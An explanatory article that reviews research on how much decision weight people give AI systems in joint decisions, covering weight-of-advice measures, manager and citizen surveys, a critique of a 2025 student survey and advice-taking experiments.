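# How much weight people give AI in joint decisions, and whether it should grow with the AI's record

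## What it means to give an AI a share of a decision

In human-AI joint decision-making, a person and an AI system each contribute a judgement to the same decision. For example, employers use AI systems to evaluate job applicants, allocate work and predict how employees will perform, and a manager often judges the same people. A judgement's decision weight is its share of the joint decision, from 0 to 100 percent.

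*Trust and AI weight* (2025), a survey study with business students in south China, explains the idea to its participants through a hiring case. A manager interviews two applicants and gives A a score of 80 and B a score of 90. An AI gives A 90 and B 80. If the manager and the AI each have 50 percent of the weight, A's combined score is 80 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.5 = 85, which ties with B's. If the AI has 30 percent and the manager 70 percent, A gets 80 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.3 = 83 and B gets 87, so the applicant the manager scored higher wins.

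| AI's decision weight | Applicant A | Applicant B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 90 | B |
| 30% | 83 | 87 | B |
| 50% | 85 | 85 | tie |
| 70% | 87 | 83 | A |

Any AI weight below 50 percent leaves B ahead here, but only because the manager and the AI have equally strong preferences, of ten points each. Suppose instead that the manager has hardly any preference and scores A at 84 and B at 86, while the AI's scores stay at 90 and 80. With a 30 percent weight for the AI, A gets 85.8 and B gets 84.2, so the AI's favourite wins. At that weight, the AI's ranking prevails over the manager's whenever the gap between the AI's two scores is more than about 2.3 times the gap between the manager's. A minority share of a numerical decision can therefore change the outcome, and its influence depends on the spread of the scores as well as on the percentage. An AI whose scores run from 20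 to 100, paired with a manager whose scores stay between 75 and 90, will settle more cases than "30 percent" suggests.

### Deciding alone, in sequence or by aggregation

In the hiring case, somebody multiplies the scores by the weights, but most ways of working with an AI involve no such step. In a 2019 paper on how organisations could combine human and AI decisions, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh distinguished three arrangements: the AI decides alone, the AI and a person act one after the other, or a rule combines their separate judgements.

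Organisations let an AI decide alone where speed matters and they can define the objective precisely. Carpanese, in *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*, a thesis reviewing the 2019 scheme, gives dynamic pricing and fraud detection as examples. People still choose the objective, so the AI's weight can be called 100 percent only for the last step, where nobody combines its judgement with a person's.

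An AI's weight is harder to express as a percentage when the AI and people act in sequence. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, describe a hiring process in which an AI checks whether each candidate reaches a threshold on a set of measurable skills, and two managers then make the final decision. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, the AI passes 20 and the managers hire one. One could put the AI's weight at zero because the managers made the final choice. But the AI also removed 980 candidates whom the managers never saw, which would suggest a very large weight. Inferring the weight properly would require knowing whom the managers would have hired from the full pool. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, treats this as a difference between formal authority and effective influence, since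 whoever controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on AI-assisted project work, separates who proposed an option from who selected it. For decisions about methods or parameters, an AI proposed and a human selected in 55.4 percent of decisions, the most common pattern. The AI made the final choice in 9.2 percent. The AI's share is therefore about six times as large when measured by the AI proposals that humans selected as when measured by final choices.

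In another common sequence, the AI recommends and a person either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by making another choice. The override rate alone doesn't show how much weight the AI has, because a low rate can mean that the person examined each recommendation and agreed, or that she never looked. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has a real ability to override the recommendation.

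Only aggregation gives the percentage a literal meaning, because there somebody writes the number down and applies it. The rule may be a vote or a weighted average. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a weighted average for organisations:

executed recommendation = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The AI's decision weight, α, is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the organisation follows a reference recommendation, which comes from a process it has validated independently, and at α = 1 it follows the AI. In Dixon's scheme, α changes as evidence about the AI comes in.

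In an early case from May 2014, according to the law firm Freshfields, the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called Vital a vote on whether to invest in particular companies, and planned to give it an equal vote on all financial decisions later. Such arrangements seem to have stayed rare. Choudhary and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not yet point to widespread use of human-AI aggregation for decisions based on predictions. So when managers are surveyed about what percentage of a decision an AI should have, most of them have probably never worked in such an arrangement.

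### Stated, revealed and warranted weight

Stated weight is the share of a decision that survey respondents say AI should have. In *Trust and AI weight*, participants read the hiring case and set a slider between 0 percent ("no weight at all") and 100 percent ("complete weight"). Haesevoets and colleagues used the same kind of slider in the 2021 work behind the much-repeated finding that people prefer a split of about 70 percent for the human and 30 percent for the AI.

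A slider answer is hard to interpret. The question in *Trust and AI weight*, at least in the article's English wording, was how much weight participants "would expect" the AI to have, so they may have answered with what they wanted or what they predicted. A single slider also combines judgements that people make separately, and an answer of "30 percent" could refer to any of them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do in work and everyday life, participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should carry out, how closely humans should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should hold final authority.

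Revealed weight is the share that an observer can infer from what people do after seeing the AI's judgement. Psychologists usually measure it with a set-up called the judge-advisor system. A participant gives a first estimate, sees some advice and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

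weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the manager first scores applicant A at 80, sees the AI's 90 and settles on 83, the weight of advice is (83 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.3. A value of 0 means she kept her original score, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. Values below 0 occur when people move away from the advice, and values above 1 occur when they go past it.

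The formula can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the manager starts at 89, the AI's score is 90 and she ends at 91, her weight of advice is 2, although she moved only two points. If she starts at exactly 90, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore cap extreme values. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the cap at a magnitude of 5.

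An average weight of advice can also hide differences between people. Ten managers who each move 30 percent of the way toward the advice average 0.3, and so do ten managers of whom three adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that people decide in two stages, first whether to use the advice at all and then how far to follow it. Across their four tasks, participants changed their answer noticeably in only 34 to 54.5 percent of responses, depending on the task and on whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI".

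Warranted weight is the share that would make the joint decision most accurate, given how good each party is and how much their errors overlap. Working it out requires a track record for both the human and the AI, meaning past judgements on the same kind of task checked against what turned out to be right. Surveys and people's behaviour cannot reveal it. When both records are known, statistical theory gives a formula for it.

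In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model a person's final estimate as a weighted average in which a source gets more weight the more precise the person believes it to be. In this model, a manager who gives an AI adviser 30 percent of the weight behaves as if the AI's precision were three-sevenths that of her prior belief. Her revealed weight reflects this perceived precision, which may be badly wrong, whereas the warranted weight depends on how accurate she and the AI really are.

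So one manager can have three different weights for the AI. She says in a survey that AI should have 30 percent. When the AI rates applicant A at 90, she moves her own rating from 80 to 85, which is a revealed weight of 50 percent. Her past results and the AI's might support 60 percent. If so, using 50 percent makes her ratings somewhat less accurate. Her stated 30 percent need not be a mistake, because a stated weight can express aims other than accuracy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people's preferences reflected the value they placed on taking part in an activity themselves, as well as trust and financial benefit.

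### Yes-or-no decisions

Percentages work differently in a yes-or-no decision such as hiring. A firm might count "hire" as 1 and "reject" as 0, and hire whenever the weighted sum is above one half. If the manager has 70 percent of the weight and votes to reject, while the AI has 30 percent and its output is "hire", the sum is 0.3 and the firm rejects the applicant. If the manager votes to hire and the AI's output is "reject", the sum is 0.7 and the firm hires the applicant. When the two agree, the weights make no difference. With two parties and fixed weights, whoever holds more than half always decides, even at 51 percent. A 30 percent share of a hiring decision, taken literally, therefore gives the AI no influence on the outcome.

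Adding a third voter can change this. If two managers hold 35 percent each and the AI holds 30, any two of the three have a majority, so the AI has as much voting power as either manager despite its smaller share. If one manager holds 51 percent and the other 19, the AI's 30 percent again gives it no power. Voting also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that a majority vote works well only if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated.

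A minority share can affect the decision again if each party also reports how confident it is. Yáñez (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, reports that combining human and machine judgements in a similar way consistently improved the team's performance. Suppose the manager leans towards rejection but thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the applicant would do well, and the AI's estimate is 90 percent. At 70/30 the combined probability is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 90 = 58.5 percent, which is above 50, so the firm hires. If the manager's estimate is 20 percent, the combined figure falls to 41 percent and the firm rejects. The AI's share can now change the decision when the manager is unsure, but a manager who is more than about 71 percent confident prevails even if the AI reports certainty.

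All of this relies on calibrated confidence figures, which means that among the cases where a party reports 80 percent confidence, it is right about 80 percent of the time. An AI that reports 99 percent confidence on every applicant would win many close cases that it should not win.

Experiments on yes-or-no decisions have the same difficulty, because a person who already agrees with the AI cannot move closer to its advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a study of how people rely on machine-learning advice, showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first choice. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed a decision that the advice confirmed. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead had people answer yes-or-no questions on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, so that they could calculate a weight of advice.

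The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent result. For example, the manager's first decisions on 100 applicants might match the AI's recommendations in 60 cases, and she might then switch to the AI's recommendation in 12 of the other 40. Her final decisions would agree with the AI 72 percent of the time, but in 60 of those 72 cases she had already agreed before seeing its advice. She followed the AI in only 30 percent of the cases where doing so meant changing her mind.

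### Trust, confidence and average accuracy

Trust in an AI is different from the weight it receives in a decision, though researchers and managers often speak of them as one thing. *Trust and AI weight* defines trust as the attitude that an agent can help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Weight is the share of a decision that a person gives the AI, and they can set it for reasons that have little to do with trust. A manager may think highly of a hiring algorithm and still give it 10 percent of the weight because she has to answer for the appointment. A bank may doubt a fraud detector and let it decide alone because no employee could react in time.

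The survey data fit this. Trust and stated weight correlated at 0.55 in the study's hiring survey and 0.56 in its performance evaluation survey, so trust leaves roughly 70 percent of the variation in weight unexplained. Even these correlations probably overstate the link, because one of the three items in the trust scale was how likely participants were to accept decision-making advice from AI, which is close to a measure of weight.

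Confidence is a separate quantity because it comes from the AI. Dixon distinguishes between an AI's probability estimates, its recommendation and its reported confidence, and wants the organisation's trust to rest mainly on outside validation of the AI's performance. Otherwise an AI could gain more weight in a decision just by reporting higher confidence.

Outside validation usually produces an average, which can differ from the AI's accuracy on the type of case being decided. Suppose 80 of 100 applications are routine and 20 come from people who are changing careers. The AI is right on 76 of the routine applications and 10 of the others, or 86 percent overall. The manager is right on 64 and 16, or 80 percent overall. Weighting by these averages would give the AI the larger say on every application, including those from career changers, where it does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no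 question and the manager is right 80 percent of the time. A single weight for all 100 applications would be too low for the routine cases or too high for the others, and quite possibly both.

The mix of cases can also change after an AI has established its record. Choudhary and colleagues mention online pricing algorithms that failed to predict customers' behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people abruptly changed how they travelled and what they bought. Any accuracy those algorithms had shown earlier was in predicting how customers behaved before that change.

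## Surveys asking what share AI should have

Researchers who ask people what share of a decision an AI should have tend to describe the AI in a few sentences and give no track record. *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) reports five such studies, with 1,025 managers in total, on how acceptable managers found different divisions of weight between humans and machines. Acceptance rose with the human share until humans had about 70 percent of the weight and machines about 30, then leveled off.

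Managers' approval levelled off at a machine share of 30 percent, and they found 10 percent about as acceptable, so the results don't show that they prefer a 70/30 split. Thirty percent is the most machine input they accepted without any loss of approval. A firm that wants to give an AI as much weight as its managers will put up with could use that figure. The results are less useful to a firm that wants to know which share its managers like best, because they show only that it is probably between 0 and 30 percent.

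### Four groups of managers

The average curve combines managers who wanted very different things. Haesevoets, De Cremer and their co-authors found four groups: about 5 percent of managers preferred machines to have more say than humans, 15 percent preferred an equal say, 50 percent wanted a human majority with some machine input, and 30 percent wanted no machine input.

These groups can produce an average of about a quarter even if few managers would choose that number. "A human majority" could mean anything from 1 to 49 percent for the machine, so the weights in this table are only illustrative:

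| Preferred arrangement | Share of managers | Illustrative AI weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine majority | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| Equality | 15% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| Human majority | 50% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| No machine input | 30% | 0% | 0 points |
| All managers | 100% | | 23.5 points |

The overall average depends heavily on the share assumed for the largest group. If its members had 10 percent in mind for the machine, the average would fall to 16 percent, and if they had 40 percent in mind, it would rise to 31 percent. Leaving out the managers who want no machine input would raise the average in the table to about 34 percent.

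If a firm gave its AI 25 percent of the weight in every decision, three in ten managers would not want the AI involved at all, and two in ten would want it to have at least twice as much weight. The survey also shows that 80 percent of managers preferred to give the AI less than half the weight. In a yes-or-no decision between one human and one AI, a fixed share below half has no effect, so under their preferred split the AI could never overrule the human.

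The average rating may plateau because most managers are indifferent between giving a machine 30 percent and giving it nothing, but the groups suggest that opposite reactions could also be cancelling out. Suppose managers rate each arrangement from 1 to 7, and a firm cuts the machine's share from 30 percent to zero. If the 30 percent of managers who want no machine input raise their rating by 2 points and the other 70 percent lower theirs by about 0.86 points, the average stays the same (0.3 × 2 ≈ 0.7 × 0.86). The firm could choose any share up to 30 percent without upsetting anyone if managers are indifferent, but would upset some of them whatever it chose if their reactions are cancelling out.

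### Decisions by government

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, describes three studies of how UK respondents saw the use of AI in public-sector decisions. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, but they did not want to exclude it entirely. They preferred it to give these people input and advice, and they thought it was better suited to less ideologically charged decisions. *Trust and AI weight* cites this work and the 2021 studies of managers when it states that people give AI 25 to 30 percent of the weight.

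Percentages from these two settings are hard to compare because the number of parties differs. For an AI, 25 percent is half of an equal share when it decides with one manager, but a full equal share when it decides with politicians, citizens and experts.

Respondents' reasons concerned legitimacy, or whether people think they should accept a decision. Political scientists distinguish three kinds: input legitimacy comes from whose views enter a decision, throughput legitimacy from a fair and open procedure, and output legitimacy from good results. Respondents thought AI added less legitimacy than the human decision-makers did. They thought it added mostly output legitimacy, and they saw human experts similarly. Someone with this view could expect an AI to be very accurate and still give it a small share, because a better track record would affect only output legitimacy and wouldn't give citizens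 a voice.

People may also give AI a share simply because it is on the list. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025), which did not involve AI, found that people wanted all three groups to take part, with different importance for each. If people generally like to involve everybody, some respondents will give a share to a listed AI even though they would never have proposed one themselves. This can't be the full explanation, since about 30 percent of the managers in the 2021 studies wanted no machine input. But it is a reason not to treat a small positive share as strong evidence that people want AI to take part.

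People who give AI a positive share may still not want it to have a vote. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment with public-sector managers and other employees, found that participants preferred AI to support decisions rather than make or share in them. Giving AI a weight in an average is a form of co-deciding, so the slider measures a share within an arrangement that many of these participants would rather avoid. A manager who wants an AI only to advise her could reasonably answer 0 percent, because it gets no vote, or 30 percent, because she expects its advice to influence her. In the experiment, participants were more hesitant about AI in practices that need interpersonal skills. Managers were slightly more inclined to implement extensive AI involvement than other employees were to accept it, especially for technical practices.

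Opinion polls usually ask whether a government should use AI at all, or whether an AI may decide alone. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 adults by the research firm Opinium. In the poll, 41 percent agreed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, while 29 percent thought governments should adopt it widely. The 41 percent is hard to compare with the roughly 30 percent of managers who wanted no machine input, because the poll combined two claims in one statement. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but usable under supervision has no good answer to give. The share who were comfortable with AI ranged from 28 percent for policing and defence to 38 percent for the National Health Service.

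The University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector* reports that about a third of people in Denmark would let an AI approve or refuse their building permit on the spot, and a fifth would use AI to give a diagnosis. An AI that decides a permit alone has 100 percent of the weight, so a third is a large share compared with the 5 percent of managers who wanted machines to have the upper hand. Much of the difference may come from the task, and a single percentage for "AI in decisions" averages over such differences. A building permit often depends on fixed rules, and respondents were asked about their own application, where speed is an obvious benefit. Managers asked about hiring or pay are considering how much of their own authority to give up.

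### Higher averages among business students

*Trust and AI weight* reports much higher figures than the 25 to 30 percent it cites. For the paper, researchers at Jinan University surveyed 111 MBA students about hiring and another 210 about performance evaluation.

| | Hiring | Performance evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 111 | 210 |
| Working as managers | 56% | 60.5% |
| Had worked with AI | 27% | 39% |
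| Average trust in AI (1 to 6) | 4.08 | 4.28 |
| Average AI weight | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Standard deviation of AI weight | 16.0 points | 20.8 points |

The gap is too large to be explained by chance in who took part. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 39 to 45 percent for hiring and about 46 to 51 percent for performance evaluation, both well above 30 percent.

The two averages also differ by about 7 points, more than chance would usually produce. People may accept more AI influence over pay and appraisal than over hiring, but different people answered the two surveys. The hiring group was 77 percent women with an average age of 37, and the other group was 47 percent women with an average age of 31. Age had almost no relation to the weights in either survey. Women gave AI slightly less weight, though not significantly, and the difference in gender mix would account for only about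 1 of the 7 points. To compare the tasks, a study would need to assign participants to them at random.

### Experience with AI went with more weight

The paper's account of experience with AI needs a correction. It reports that experience correlated negatively with trust in AI in both surveys, and with the weight people gave AI in the performance survey. A reader would conclude that people who had worked with AI thought less of it.

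The reported averages suggest the opposite. In the hiring survey, 27 percent of participants had experience with AI, and the experience variable averaged 1.73. That matches a coding of 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no" (0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 2 = 1.73), whereas the reverse coding would give 1.27. In the performance survey, 39 percent had experience, and the reported average of 1.61 also fits only if 1 means "yes". A high value therefore means no experience, and a negative correlation means that experienced participants gave AI more trust or more weight.

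The experience variable's negative correlation with familiarity with AI (−0.42 in the hiring survey and −0.51 in the performance survey) also supports this reading. If a high value meant experience, people who had worked with AI would be much less familiar with it than people who had not, which is implausible.

Judging from the correlations, participants in the performance survey who had worked with AI gave it about 8 points more weight than those who had not, roughly 53 percent against 45. In the hiring survey, the estimated difference was only about 2 points and not statistically significant. The Danish report similarly found that support for AI in the public sector depended more on how often people used AI than on their age.

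These surveys don't show that working with AI made anyone give it more weight. People who already thought well of AI may have been more likely to seek it out, and some employers may have introduced AI for work it does well. The surveys also didn't record whether participants' experience had been good or bad.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The paper's abstract describes all the participants as managers, but about four in ten were ordinary employees. In both surveys, employees gave AI about 7 points less than managers did, so including them lowered the average. The managers alone averaged roughly 45 percent for hiring and 51 percent for performance evaluation, so comparing managers with managers makes the gap larger. Experience with AI doesn't explain the gap either, since participants who had none still averaged about 41 and 45 percent.

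The share of participants who wanted no AI input was at most about half that among the managers of 2021. The reported averages and standard deviations limit how many can have set the slider to 0 percent. With an average of 41.7 and a standard deviation of 16, at most about 13 percent can have done so, because a larger group at zero would have made the standard deviation larger. The limit for the performance survey is about 15 percent.

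The instructions may have discouraged an answer of zero. Participants read that their company "introduces AI agent as your colleague" and that the weights of both parties determine the final decision, so answering 0 percent would have meant rejecting the premise. But fewer answers of zero can explain only part of the gap. In the illustrative calculation above, leaving out every manager who wanted no machine input raised the average from 23.5 to about 34 percent, still below the Jinan figures.

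Before setting the slider, all participants read an example in which they and the AI each had 50 percent of the decision-making power. People's numerical answers often drift toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, and the performance survey's average of 48.6 percent is close enough to 50 to suggest it. But to explain the averages if people would otherwise have said 30 percent, the example would have to move them 58 percent of the way to 50 in the hiring survey and 93 percent in the performance survey. Both groups saw the same split, so the example can't explain why their averages differ. The Jinan scenario was adapted from the 2021 work, and if the earlier scenario contained a similar example, anchoring would explain little of the gap between the two studies' results. Researchers could test for anchoring by randomly assigning participants to see an example of 20/80,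 50/50 or 80/20 and comparing their answers.

The two papers were published four years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Growing familiarity with AI could have raised stated weights over that time. In *Trust and AI weight*, participants who were more familiar with AI gave it more weight, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.32. Extending that relation in a straight line to the lowest level of familiarity gives predicted weights of about 31 percent for hiring and 32 percent for performance evaluation, very close to the 2021 figure. But familiarity could explain the whole gap only if it caused people to give AI more weight and nearly all the managers in 2021 were extremely unfamiliar with AI.

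Surveys do not suggest that trust in AI simply rose over these years. The University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in 17 countries before the commercial release of ChatGPT. A later edition covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. CFOtech Australia's *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (2025) reports that trust remained a significant hurdle even as more people used AI. Because the two editions covered different sets of countries, a difference between their overall averages would not necessarily mean that anyone had changed their mind.

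Trust might explain more of the gap between the business students in south China and the managers in the 2021 studies. Participants who scored one point higher on the six-point trust scale gave AI about 11 percentage points more weight on average in the hiring survey, and about 13 more in the performance survey. At those rates, participants with a trust score of about 3 would give AI 30 percent in both surveys, but the average trust scores were just above 4. If the students trust AI about one point more than the managers did, that would account for most of the gap. Researchers could test this by giving the same survey questions to managers in several countries.

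The participants were also volunteers who answered during or around their MBA classes for course credit. They may have been more curious about AI than managers in general, or more eager to look modern to their business school. The setting, the wording and higher trust could all have contributed, but the surveys differ in too many ways for their results to show how much each one did.

### How far trust explains the answers

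*Trust and AI weight* concludes that trust increases the weight people give AI, partly by making them more willing to collaborate with it. In the performance survey, one additional point of trust was directly associated with 7.7 points more weight, and with another 3.3 to 4.8 points through willingness to collaborate.

These correlations are between answers that the same people gave in one sitting. Nobody varied participants' trust experimentally, so the correlations don't show that greater trust leads people to give AI more weight. Participants also answered questions about trust and their plans to collaborate with AI immediately before they set the slider. Someone who has just said she plans to collaborate with AI often may feel that choosing 10 percent would look inconsistent, so the question order could have raised both the weights and their correlation with trust.

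A result about free will adds to this suspicion. Participants in the performance survey said how far they agreed with statements such as "AI has free will" and "AI has the ability to make decisions". The researchers expected that participants who saw a lot of free will in AI would find it threatening, and that their trust would then have less effect on their willingness to collaborate. The link between trust and willingness was somewhat weaker among these participants (the 3.3 points above) than among those who saw little free will in AI (the 4.8 points).

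But participants who saw more free will in AI tended to give it more weight. The simple correlation was 0.54, almost as high as the correlation between trust and weight. Perhaps participants took the statements about free will as being about competence, since an agent that can make decisions seems a better candidate for a share of them. Or some participants may tend to give high answers. On all of these scales a high answer was favourable to AI or credited it with more ability, so that habit alone would make trust, willingness, free will and weight rise together.

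### Accuracy, stakes and time

The only description of the AI's ability in the Jinan scenario is that AI "also has decision-making capabilities", so participants had to imagine how good it was. Two managers who both think an AI should get more weight than a person only if it makes fewer mistakes might still give very different answers, because one imagines a crude keyword filter and the other a system that outperforms experienced recruiters. Thirty percent would be too much for some AIs and too little for others, so nobody can call that answer a mistake without a stated accuracy.

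Some of respondents' concerns about AI have little to do with how often it is right. In the Australian results of the 2023 survey, the University of Queensland (2023) reported that 75 percent of respondents were concerned about risks, which included privacy breaches, misuse, job losses and the erosion of human rights as well as inaccurate or biased results. Only 35 percent thought there were enough safeguards, laws and regulations. Respondents who give AI a low weight could be expressing any of these concerns. Evidence that an AI predicts job performance well would address the concern about accuracy but not the one about privacy.

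In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants delegated a decision to either an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm in 66 percent of cases, and this share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. This doesn't contradict the surveys of managers, because participants were choosing between an algorithm and somebody else. In the slider surveys, any share given to the AI comes out of the respondent's own, and people tend to favour their own opinion over anyone's advice. But the result does show that people who are reluctant to give AI a majority share in their own decisions don't necessarily prefer humans to algorithms in general.

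The Jinan participants also risked nothing by their answers. They received course credits, and their slider settings did not affect whether any applicant got or lost a job. *Toward human-centered AI management* lists three sources of bias in studies that ask people to react to hypothetical scenarios about AI managers. People mispredict how they would feel, draw on media coverage, and replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a participant asked what share an AI should have in performance evaluation might instead answer whether she likes AI. The strong correlation between trust and weight would appear if many participants did this, but also if they thought carefully and gave more weight to an AI they had good reason to trust.

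The same paper reports a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its 504 participants worked under either AI or human management, and the two groups did not differ significantly in performance, intrinsic motivation, commitment or how fair they found their treatment. Being managed by an AI is different from sharing a decision with one, and Mechanical Turk workers may already be used to software organising their tasks. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that reactions to an imagined AI predict reactions to a real one.

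A single survey also cannot show how the weight people say they would give an AI changes with evidence about it. The managers surveyed in 2021 and the business students surveyed in 2025 were different groups, and the experienced participants, who gave AI more weight, may have differed from the others before they ever used it. To measure the effect of a record, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they see it, or describe the same AI with different records to randomly chosen groups. One Jinan participant who answered 42 percent might have gone up to 80 after learning that the AI had been right about 95 of the last 100 hires, while another who gave the same answer might have kept it whatever the record was.

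## Experiments measuring how far people move towards AI advice

People discount advice from other people too. In *Taking Advice* (1997), the psychologists Harvey and Fischer found that participants moved only about 20 to 30 percent of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for this tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than equally good advice from others. People probably do this because they know how they reached their own estimate but can't see how the adviser reached theirs.

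The advisers in these experiments were human, yet people gave their advice about as little weight as managers and citizens say an AI should have, which is 25 to 30 percent. A manager who moves 30 percent of the way towards an AI's estimate may therefore be treating it as she would a colleague's. To find out whether she thinks less of AI advice than of human advice, researchers have to give people the same advice and change only whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

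### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph. The average weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess to the advice, was 0.45 when the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people.

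The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Whether people prefer advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people can also depend on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants advice drawn from the average answers of earlier human participants, and told everyone that the adviser was right 80 percent of the time. One group read that the advice came from an AI, and the other read that it came from people. The table gives the share of answers that participants changed noticeably after seeing the advice.

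| Task | "AI" label | "Human" label | Who participants thought would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 52.3% | 46.0% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 54.5% | 48.2% | AI |
| Guessing income from census data | 47.5% | 41.8% | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% | Human |

Participants used advice more often when it came from the source they thought was better at the task. But the researchers asked for that opinion after the tasks, so some participants may have rated their adviser highly because they had just followed it. The label made a difference of only about 6 percentage points, and under either label participants kept 46 to 66 percent of their answers unchanged, so most of the resistance in this experiment was to advice in general.

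When participants changed an answer, how far they moved did not differ significantly between the two labels in any of the four tasks. This is the main evidence for the two-stage model, since the label seems to affect whether people use the advice but not how far they then follow it. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia, and again found that the label had no effect on how far people moved.

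Because participants leave so many answers unchanged, an average weight of 30 percent implies that they move much further on the answers they do change. If they change 54.5 percent of their answers, the highest share in the table, those changes must go about 55 percent of the way to the advice on average. If they change only 34 percent, the changes must go about 88 percent of the way.

Participants were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it, and when the advice was stated with more confidence. People who do this vary the AI's weight from case to case instead of giving it a fixed percentage.

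### Two measures, two answers

The measure researchers choose can determine whether people appear to give advice less or more than half the weight in their decisions. Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online experiment, the City Manager Game, with 69 participants on a university course. In each round, participants read about a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, and made a forecast. They then saw a recommendation and made a final forecast, which counted for 75 percent of the round's score.

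Participants were told that the recommendation came from an "enterprise AI" (the city's decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance to control what each participant saw, and no AI or expert made any forecasts. Each source was the only adviser in two rounds.

| Source | Fitted weight | 95% confidence interval | Average weight of advice |
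|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

Both columns of weights describe the same forecasts. The fitted weight is above half for every source and highest for the enterprise AI, while the average weight of advice is below half for every source and lowest for the enterprise AI.

The two measures differ in how much each round counts. For the average weight of advice, Liu and Sinchaisri worked out how far each participant moved in each round and took the mean, so a round counts equally whether the advice was close to the first forecast or far from it. (They left out rounds in which the two were less than five units apart.) The fitted weight is the single number that best predicts all the final forecasts together, in the sense of making the squared prediction errors as small as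 possible. In practice, this means that each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice:

fitted weight = sum of (gap² × weight of advice) / sum of gap²

Suppose a participant moves 20 percent of the way towards the AI's advice in a first round, where the gap is 10 units, and 60 percent in a second, where it is 100 units. Her average weight of advice is 0.4. Her fitted weight is (100 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.6) / 10,100, or about 0.6, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

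The higher fitted weights in the experiment therefore mean that participants tended to move a larger fraction of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast. The average weight of advice is the better measure of how people treat advice in a typical decision, while the fitted weight is the better measure of how much the advice changes the forecasts in total, because most of the movement happens when the gap is large. The fitted weight is also less stable, because a few participants with wild first forecasts can change it a lot. When Liu and Sinchaisri added five more participants, the enterprise AI's fitted weight rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

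Neither column is good evidence of whether people prefer AI or a human expert. The sources advised on different tasks, and everyone saw them in the same order. The differences in average weight of advice are also small enough to be due to chance.

In two further rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AIs. They gave the enterprise AI a fitted weight of 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28, and kept 0.35 for their own forecast. The two AIs' combined weight was 0.65, the same as the enterprise AI had received alone. Adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the weight participants gave the enterprise AI, not the weight they gave their own forecast, though the tasks were again different.

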